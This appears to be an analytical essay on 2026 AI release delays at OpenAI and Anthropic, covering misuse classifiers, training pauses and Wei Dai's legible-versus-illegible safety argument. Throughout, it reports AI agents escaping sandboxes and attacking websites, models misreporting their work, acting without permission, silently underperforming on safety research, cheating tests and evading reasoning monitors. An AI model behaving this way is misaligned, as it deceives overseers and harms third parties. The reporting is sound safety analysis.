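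OpenAI added monitors to keep Astra from acting on its own. They read the model's reasoning and actions and stop any task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest problems in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

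Astra's perfect result is less reassuring if the model could tell that it was being tested, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how often the models reasoned about the test itself. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did. By the post's count, OpenAI compared Sol and Astra on this in only three evaluations, and Sol reasoned about the test more often in two of them.

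OpenAI had also found that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, mostly when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed this at the launch and said it took the trend seriously. It released the model anyway because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September, OpenAI was still testing the safeguards with a new round of attacks. It therefore released Astra when it judged the remaining risk acceptable, before it had answered all of its questions.

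### Selling Astra without its hacking skills

OpenAI shortened the safety work by limiting what it released. The public version of Astra reviews code for security problems and helps patch them, but it refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real (Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*). At first only a small group of testers could use the advanced abilities. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity organisations.

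Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would obstruct some legitimate security work. It also warned customers that the monitors might interrupt long tasks that had no obvious connection to hacking.

Two later dates therefore matter to customers who do security work. They could use the advanced abilities only after OpenAI approved their access, and could work without false alarms only after OpenAI improved the classifiers. A better classifier in August might have helped these customers more than it affected the launch date.

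### A delay of one to six weeks

OpenAI seems to have had a planned release date for Astra, but it hadn't announced one, so outsiders can't measure the delay directly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration it would delay the release. Sam Altman said at the launch that the company had needed "some extra time" to meet its safety and alignment standards.

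OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and released it 27 days later. If the model was otherwise ready to sell on the day of the announcement, the extra cyber safeguards delayed it by 27 days. But OpenAI had only preliminary evaluations then and hadn't finished arranging outside tests. If Astra still needed three weeks of ordinary testing, as long as METR had with GPT-5, it would have been ready on 28 August, and the Critical finding delayed it by only six days.

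The earlier pause in training could have added as much as two weeks of delay if it ended before 7 August and Astra's developers couldn't make up the lost time. Together, the two delays come to at most 41 days. Better misuse classifiers could have shortened only the later delay. To shorten the training pause, OpenAI would have needed research computers that its agents couldn't break out of.

The other requirements probably didn't set the date. Paying subscribers got access only days after the first selected customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so a chip shortage can't have held up general availability for long. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and launched only two days later. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also came out on 1 September, which gave OpenAI another reason to hurry. But a company can't prepare a launch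 of this size in two days, so OpenAI must have chosen the approximate date before Anthropic's release, though it may have expected that release.

OpenAI took less than half the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, which may be partly because it started early. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch since then, so by August it only needed to extend a working system.

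### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again after an agent in training reaches the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
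| 29 September | OpenAI's developer conference, where it upgrades its cheaper model to GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes a safety report on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The Wall Street Journal broke the news after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the interview, says the launch was days or weeks away, so the product and the chips were probably close to ready.

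Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reports its work to the user.

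The phrase suggests a narrow failure, but the press accounts of the interview give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how narrow it was. They also can't tell whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results.

OpenAI had released an earlier model with a similar fault. It disclosed in the GPT-5.6 system card that the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its own staff, in about one task in 400 the model did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or inventing research results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that METR caught the model breaking the rules of its tests more than any public model it had evaluated. METR estimated that the model could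 handle tasks 11.3 hours long if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours long if it counted as success.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite these results, so getting worse at staying within scope didn't automatically stop a launch. By late September, OpenAI had good reasons to be stricter. A model that can break into well-protected systems does more damage when it exceeds its instructions, and the company had seen its agents do so at Hugging Face. If OpenAI raised its standard over the summer, it may have rejected a model in September that it would have released in June. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have regressed further than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

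### Safety fault or product fault?

Agents can go wrong in ways that harm different people:

| Fault | Who suffers |
|---|---|
| Giving up when a task gets hard | The customer |
| Misreporting what it did | The customer, and anyone who supervises the agent through its reports |
| Acting without permission | The customer and outsiders, though the agent may finish more jobs |
| Helping an attacker | Outsiders |

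Jain's two complaints, in the second and third rows, are both partly about product quality. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as needing "fewer retries, which means less rework", and customers can't save on rework if they have to check whether the agent did what it reported.

A simple calculation shows how dishonesty can cancel out a gain in ability. Suppose an agent completes a share *p* of its jobs, and each completed job is worth *v* to the customer. It admits some of its failures, which cost nothing extra, but hides a share *q* of them, and each hidden failure costs the customer *L*. The average value of a job is

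$$V = pv - (1-p)\,qL$$

If *v* is $50 and *L* is $400, an agent that completes 90% of its jobs and hides 5% of its failures is worth $43 a job. A more capable agent that completes 94% but hides 30% of its failures is worth $39.80. These numbers are invented, but a company with similar figures would keep selling the first agent even if it had no interest in safety.

Misreporting is also a safety problem, because people supervise agents partly by reading their reports. OpenAI now uses its models for its own research, and the GPT-6.2 system card describes the danger that a model could mislead researchers about experiments and so corrupt the safety measures for later models. Customers who use a model only for tasks such as making spreadsheets have little reason to care about this risk.

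Acting without permission is a clearer safety fault than lying to the customer. Some customers may like an agent that gets round obstacles, as long as somebody else bears the damage. The owners of the websites that OpenAI's agents broke into weren't OpenAI's customers in those cases. Without lawsuits or public anger, a company would lose less business over this fault than over lying to its customers.

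The two kinds of quality can also conflict in training. Rewarding a model for finishing jobs may teach it to push past limits, but rewarding restraint may teach it to give up too soon, which OpenAI calls laziness. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but fell short on scope and reporting. Jain described this as a trade-off and said OpenAI had to find the right balance.

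That trade-off is a problem for the idea that the last requirement to be met sets the release date. OpenAI might have had one version of the model that was diligent enough and another, more cautious version that stayed within scope, but it still couldn't have launched until a single version did both. That could happen later than the date on which either requirement was first met. A safety fix can therefore be worth more than it seems, because a training method that keeps an agent within its limits without making it lazy removes a safety fault and also improves the product.

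GPT-6 Astra had already had a product fault that may have come from its safety training. In late August, OpenAI received complaints that the model was doing less than it could on some tasks without saying so, and ran tests to find out why. Inc. Russia reports that Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the job was safety research, compared with 16% when the job was measuring a model's basic abilities. Astra had invented obstacles and left out work without telling anyone. OpenAI suspected that its safety training had accidentally rewarded the model for evading sensitive tasks instead of refusing them openly. The company also found an automatic grader that favored silent refusals, but no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging the research.

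The fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra was both a safety problem and a product problem. Safety probably mattered more to the decision, because the model was more capable than the one on sale, OpenAI had reduced the fault that only customers would mind, and the head of safety explained the decision. The record can't show what OpenAI would have done about an agent that overstepped its limits but always reported honestly.

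### What OpenAI gave up

The cancellation was a smaller setback for OpenAI than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and was still the company's best model. OpenAI (2026) had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on 22 September. It also had other announcements for the conference on 29 September, including always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra.

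OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, within a day of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra (Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*). It cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's prices. It was only a partial substitute, since OpenAI sells Sol for everyday work and Astra for the hardest projects. But the two lines can perform similarly; OpenAI says the next version of Sol came within half a point of the next Astra on one programming test. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October, when OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests for deceiving users and ignoring warnings. OpenAI was therefore still releasing models that autumn, and it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved.

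OpenAI also kept most of the value of what it had spent on training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the faults, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The cancellation therefore meant replacing one round of post-training with another.

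OpenAI lost some sales of its most expensive model to customers who wanted something better than GPT-6 Astra, and some of them may have gone to Anthropic. Neither loss appears in the press reports. Both are probably small compared with what Anthropic gave up by keeping Mythos-class models off the market in the spring, when it had nothing comparable on sale.

Releasing the model that week would also have made any later incident harder for OpenAI to defend in court, because the company knew the agent was more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI had just told the New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had already admitted break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system and elsewhere, and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images to photo-sharing sites. Florida's attorney general was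 asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

This pressure gave OpenAI a commercial reason to act safely and to talk about it. But its explanation is more believable than most corporate statements about safety. OpenAI named specific faults, and it was embarrassing to admit that its newest model deceived users more than the old one. If the problem had been weak performance, OpenAI could have quietly waited, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Pro. The pressure probably made OpenAI apply its standard more strictly, but it didn't create the faults.

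### Training resumes without the internet

OpenAI was poorly placed to repair GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the model. Retraining it would have required reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had paused on its frontier models on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's services, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, restricted its networks further and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this three weeks later.

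OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without internet access for now. After the Hugging Face incident, it had left a few connections open for tasks such as logging and authentication, and its agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as calling the full cutoff the responsible approach given the state of alignment research and monitoring. Cutting the connection was enough to let OpenAI restart training without solving the alignment problem. It wouldn't have made GPT-6.1 Astra fit to sell, because customers' agents often need the internet to do their jobs.

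### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing fix

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra than they would have under the planned October launch. A method that fixed both faults in time would have shortened their wait by at most that much. The 11-day training pause accounts for part of the wait, and OpenAI said on 30 November that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

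OpenAI probably spent some of the wait improving the product, and might have finished sooner if it had only wanted to repair GPT-6.1 Astra. It charged 20% less for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost.

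Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains why OpenAI cancelled the earlier model but not what changed to make the new one acceptable. OpenAI's system card, whose main findings thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doesn't seem to describe a fix either. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on a job.

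That omission is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was looking for dishonesty about obstacles by then. It may have greatly reduced the problem since September and judged the remainder tolerable. Or it may have lowered its standard by November, with Anthropic's share listing days away and its own funding round under way. The two models' scores on the same test would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

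OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with expanded monitoring despite other regressions. It found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted the model's refusals before the launch, which Zvi thinks only partly solved the problem. The model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Zvi argues that this awareness of tests weakens the other findings, because a model that recognises a test can score as well as its predecessor and still behave worse in use.

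## Anthropic's holds of autumn 2026

Thirteen days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Dario Amodei described three holds at Anthropic and named the missing safeguard for one of them.

The holds grew out of an argument Amodei made in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, researchers could use an extra year or two to make AI much safer.

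Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they had. He didn't mean halting training. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then companies in democracies to coordinate, and finally governments to coordinate worldwide. In September, Anthropic committed only to the first step. By the time Amodei published Part 2 on 30 November, it had also slowed some of its own work.

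### Three decisions that press reports merged

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two holds affecting existing models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on a model that Anthropic hasn't yet trained.

| Decision | What has to wait | Stated purpose | When the wait ends |
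|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | New frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | When the classifiers are good enough for more capable models |
| Delay of full internal deployment | Unrestricted staff use of one frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Delay of pretraining | Training of the next model | Security of the weights and better alignment | January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |

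Johnson's article opens by reporting a six-week pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the six weeks apply to the model that doesn't exist yet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had paused a training run, but according to Amodei the run hadn't started.

Each hold needs a different remedy: a better classifier to stop customers from misusing a model that is waiting for release, and a more secure data centre to protect the next model's weights from thieves.

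### Waiting for better classifiers

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, "pushing back some model launches", until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to Johnson, he said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

No earlier hold came with such a clear condition. When Altman delayed gpt-oss, he didn't specify which tests remained. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted "progress" on its safeguards before it sold a Mythos-class model widely, but it hadn't announced a launch that the safeguards were delaying. In November it pushed back launches it had already scheduled, so it presumably expected the models, the product and the chips to be ready by those dates. If so, the launches should need only better classifiers, and each day saved on those would bring the release forward by a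 day, until some other requirement took longer.

Even this condition may combine safety with product quality, because a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Amodei gave no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that a classifier blocks 98% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests at its usual setting, and 99.5% and 6% at a stricter one. If Anthropic required only that the classifier block 99.5% of attacks, it could release the model today with the stricter setting. If it is waiting for a classifier that blocks 99.5% of attacks and only 1% of harmless requests, part of the wait is for customers' convenience. In June Anthropic accepted a strict, clumsy filter so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It may have concluded that even a filter like that would miss too much with the models now waiting.

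Amodei also didn't name the models or say when the pause began, when they were originally due to launch, or when they will launch now. One of them may be an internal model that METR studied at Anthropic in the autumn. thezvi identifies it as "Model 4" and considers it reasonably close in capability to Mythos 5.2, but nobody has confirmed that it is on hold.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are one model with different safeguards. In its system card, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic rated the model above its previous best in general capability. METR found an early version substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a program can check. Yet Fable 5.2's safeguards against hacking were similar to those of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

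If the pause began after 9 November, it had lasted at most 21 days when Amodei announced it. If it began earlier, Anthropic made an exception for the best model it had ever put on sale, perhaps because it thought the existing classifiers were good enough for it. The release dates don't show which is true, because Anthropic had gone 48 days between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and 21 days without another launch would have looked normal.

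The next launch will provide better evidence. If Anthropic launches the model soon after a new classifier blocks attacks that the old one missed, Amodei's explanation will be much stronger. If it launches the model with Fable 5.2's classifiers instead, it has probably changed its standard.

### The next model moves to January

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks because it had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models. Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. But in September he had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The attack may therefore have influenced the new requirements without directly causing the delay.

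Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic was using the time. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal.

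A chip shortage is a possible rival explanation. Anthropic's share prospectus described a deal to rent chips from SpaceX's AI business for up to $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic as expecting the last of that capacity in December 2026. If the next model needed those chips, Anthropic couldn't have trained it at full scale in November. But Anthropic also rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the quoted terms of the SpaceX deal don't tie those chips to the next model.

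The restricted clusters make it harder to separate safety from chip supply as reasons for a hold, because Anthropic might have had plenty of chips in ordinary clusters in November but too few in clusters that met its new security standard.

A six-week delay in training doesn't have to delay the release by six weeks. Suppose Anthropic had planned to start training on 20 November and needs 150 days from then to have a product. The model would have been ready on 19 April, but starting on 1 January moves that to 31 May. If the more powerful model's classifiers won't be ready until 10 May, Anthropic couldn't have sold it before then, and the training delay loses it 21 days of sales instead of 42. If the classifiers take until June, it loses none, so training late does less commercial harm the longer the classifiers take.

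UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said smaller-scale research was continuing during the delay and would make up for part of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had disclosed the training delay to investors on 26 October, 35 days before the essay, in a prospectus with about 94 pages of risk factors. According to NDTV, the stated purpose was to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Amodei later gave better alignment as a second purpose, as StanislavKrym's excerpt shows. Companies have a commercial reason to protect trade secrets, so the explanation given to investors makes the delay look less like a sacrifice.

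Anthropic also warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take similar measures. In the latest quarter the article reports, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* describes an earlier draft in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive.

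These figures suggest that a long pause in general release would be expensive, but they don't show how expensive, because many customers would keep paying for the older models. A short pause might cost very little, since Fable 5.2 was new.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises Anthropic's warning that an earthquake, a conflict with China or a trade restriction could interrupt its supply of chips, which depends on advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC. That is a general risk, and Anthropic didn't give it as the reason for the training delay. Anthropic also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The pause in general release fits that description, because outsiders know which safeguard has to improve but not how Anthropic will decide that it has.

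thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. In his summary, it would admit embedded evaluators but otherwise pace itself only if the whole industry did, and its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. He thought it was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A month later Amodei announced holds that no rival had agreed to match. Anthropic may have wanted to sound like an ordinary company to investors, or it may have considered six weeks too small a delay to count as pacing the frontier.

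### The sceptics' case

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against taking the holds at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the delayed training run or will see the day it starts, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Meanwhile, the company kept selling new models, releasing Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

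The prospectus weakens part of this argument. Anthropic used it to disclose the training delay before the original November start date had passed, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Amodei didn't invent the delay for the essay. But the only evidence for the pause in general release is his word. He announced it after the listing and gave no dates.

The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is weak evidence for either side. Index funds were forced to buy the shares, investors already knew about the training delay, and the price was recovering from a steep fall. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Even if the essay caused some of the rise, investors may have liked the idea of a law that burdens smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

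Tech Trenches suspects Anthropic of wanting such a law, and contrasts Amodei's public proposals with a draft bill the company had been promoting privately in Congress. The leaked draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In the essay, Amodei asked for much broader powers to block models that lack adequate safeguards. The difference is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic will lobby hard for his proposals, but it has little bearing on whether the classifiers were ready.

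thezvi has a more specific complaint about the November launch. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's own research. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that using the model internally didn't double its rate of progress, so the model hadn't crossed the threshold. thezvi objects that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which doesn't rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. It explained that it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

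That explanation may be true, but the timing was convenient for Anthropic, which released the model under one judgement and announced a stricter one a day later. thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to keep it below the threshold, since METR had tested an earlier version that was better at such work. He offers no direct evidence. If he is right, the threshold changed the model Anthropic sold but did not delay its launch.

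### What METR could check

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to WPXI, they reviewed internal data and interviewed employees. In their report of 5 November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

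This supports Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down, and makes six weeks a larger concession than it sounds. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as a year ago, six weeks now bring about as much progress as eleven weeks did then. But the measurement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR found its evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

The report doesn't settle the dispute about the release dates. METR finished this review before November, when Anthropic was due to start the training run, so it couldn't have seen whether the run started on time. Johnson reports that Anthropic now has METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as embedded evaluators. Any of them could in principle compare the old and new schedules to see which launches Anthropic delayed, and compare the classifiers' scores before and after the pause.

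It is uncertain whether evaluators will have enough access. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In his commentary on Part 2, thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because both companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator might be able to confirm a planned start date without revealing any trade secrets, so Anthropic could easily allow more disclosure here.

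### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic sometimes restricts a model even for its own staff. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed one model's full internal deployment and limited its use "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls." Such controls matter before release because a model could take harmful actions inside the company. Amodei used the past tense, so the delay may already have ended.

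Anthropic is also trying out a more general rule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, staff can use it during that time for safety, alignment and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require a hold of 60 to 90 days.

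The 14 days cost Anthropic much less than two weeks of progress, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction *g*, a wait of *w* days sets the research back by

$$\frac{w \times g}{1+g}$$

days. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait costs about 1.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days costs about five to eight. The cost is lower still if Anthropic would have spent some of those days testing the model before letting staff use it. A new model that doubled the speed of research would make the 14-day wait cost a full week, so the rule costs most with the models that Amodei is most worried about.

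How much the rule restricts also depends on what Anthropic calls safety work. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July, safety received 12% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI-driven research. If that share still holds, the rule covers most of that research. But Anthropic decides which projects qualify for the exemption, and Tech Trenches points out that the company hasn't said whether anyone checks the 14 days or keeps a log of what the model did.

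After those two weeks, Anthropic can use a new model to develop its successor, even if general release has to wait months for better classifiers. The pause therefore reduces Anthropic's sales but doesn't necessarily slow its research. Anthropic's most capable model at any given time may also be one that outsiders can't buy or test.

### Google and OpenAI kept releasing models

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out the day after GPT-6.2 Astra. Google claimed that Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, and coding is one of the main uses of Claude. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, a development that Amodei gave as a reason to slow down.

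OpenAI published its own call for limits on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people an AI may become. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to promise the same. Tech Trenches notes that they specified no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The proposed limit applied to future systems and didn't require OpenAI to withdraw or delay any model it was then selling.

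Anthropic was therefore holding back new models while its two main rivals sold theirs. In February it had dropped its pledge to pause because it didn't want to stop alone. In November it did stop alone, though only in a limited way, but Johnson reads the essay as suggesting that it won't stand by while competitors pass it. Each strong release from Google or OpenAI gives Anthropic another reason to finish the classifiers quickly, or to decide that the ones it has are good enough.

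## Whether solving a safety problem brings a release forward

In November 2026, Anthropic was holding back new models until its misuse classifiers were good enough for them. Improving those classifiers may therefore bring the next launches forward. Most people would call that a success, because customers get the models sooner and attackers find them harder to misuse. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, had argued a year earlier that such work could do more harm than good.

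### Dai's argument

Dai made the argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which he posted in November 2025. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. Real problems lie on a spectrum, but Dai sorts them into two groups to keep the argument simple:

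1. Leaders probably won't deploy an AI, or allow anyone else to, while a legible problem looks unsolved.
2. If researchers solve the legible problems, leaders will therefore deploy very powerful AI sooner.
3. Leaders may well deploy it while illegible problems remain, because they don't recognise them.
4. Earlier deployment leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future). He compares it to research that makes AI more capable, because both bring deployment closer.

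Dai would like more people to make illegible problems legible. Leaders who understand a problem have a reason to delay deployment, so he considers explaining it almost as good as solving it. But once leaders understand it, solving it also brings deployment forward, so he thinks researchers should be ready to move on to a more obscure problem.

When asked for examples of legible problems, Dai mentioned models that say they want to wipe out humanity or that help people build biological weapons. He left illegible examples out of the post because he expected readers to dismiss them as unreal. One that came up in the discussion was who decides when and how to correct a very powerful AI, if people can correct it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have held back a release over this question.

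Dai's first step is about what leaders believe, so a fix that only makes a problem look solved would end the wait as quickly as a real one, but leave the danger in place.

### Do leaders wait?

Many commenters on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that first step, which one of them called "the halt assumption". They gave examples of leaders who went ahead anyway. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Microsoft had released the Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which produced insults and falsehoods. Another commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that describes how a company wants its model to behave. Improving the spec would therefore make the models better without making them arrive sooner.

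The Pentagon contract is the weakest of these examples, because it shows a customer overlooking a fault in a product that was already on sale. Bing is stronger, since Microsoft had seen complaints about the chatbot before the launch. But another commenter replied that current models aren't very dangerous, so a company's willingness to release them reveals little about what it would do with a dangerous one. Anthropic has since kept a model off general sale because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI has cancelled one that exceeded its instructions. Those cases support Dai's assumption for a few well-understood dangers. But Anthropic also dropped its general pledge to pause because competitors weren't pausing, which supports the doubters.

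Dai replied that the argument still works if one replaces "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". That answers the counterexamples but makes the argument harder to use, because a researcher now has to know which requirement is holding up which release, when before she could just ask what executives understand.

The two versions of the argument can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to pursue the same project. OpenAI's leaders understood that GPT-4o needed tests for catastrophic risk, so the problem was legible, but they had already fixed the launch date. Faster tests would have made that launch safer without making it earlier, so the restated argument gives no reason to avoid such work.

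### Conditions for an earlier release

A safety fix can bring a release forward only if safety work would otherwise have finished last. Nobody may ever see a delay, because work done early enough can prevent it. Anthropic began preparing safeguards months before it released Claude Opus 4, and might have had to hold the model back if it had started later. One commenter on Dai's post recalled a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, described a similar way of choosing projects. As the commenter understood it, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are neglecting now but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI. If he chooses well, the solution is ready when the company needs it.

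For a fix to bring a release forward, the developer must also be waiting because of the problem it solves. OpenAI held GPT-4 back partly to avoid starting a race, and Anthropic held back the first Claude until rivals had released similar models. Making the models better at refusing harmful requests would not have addressed either concern.

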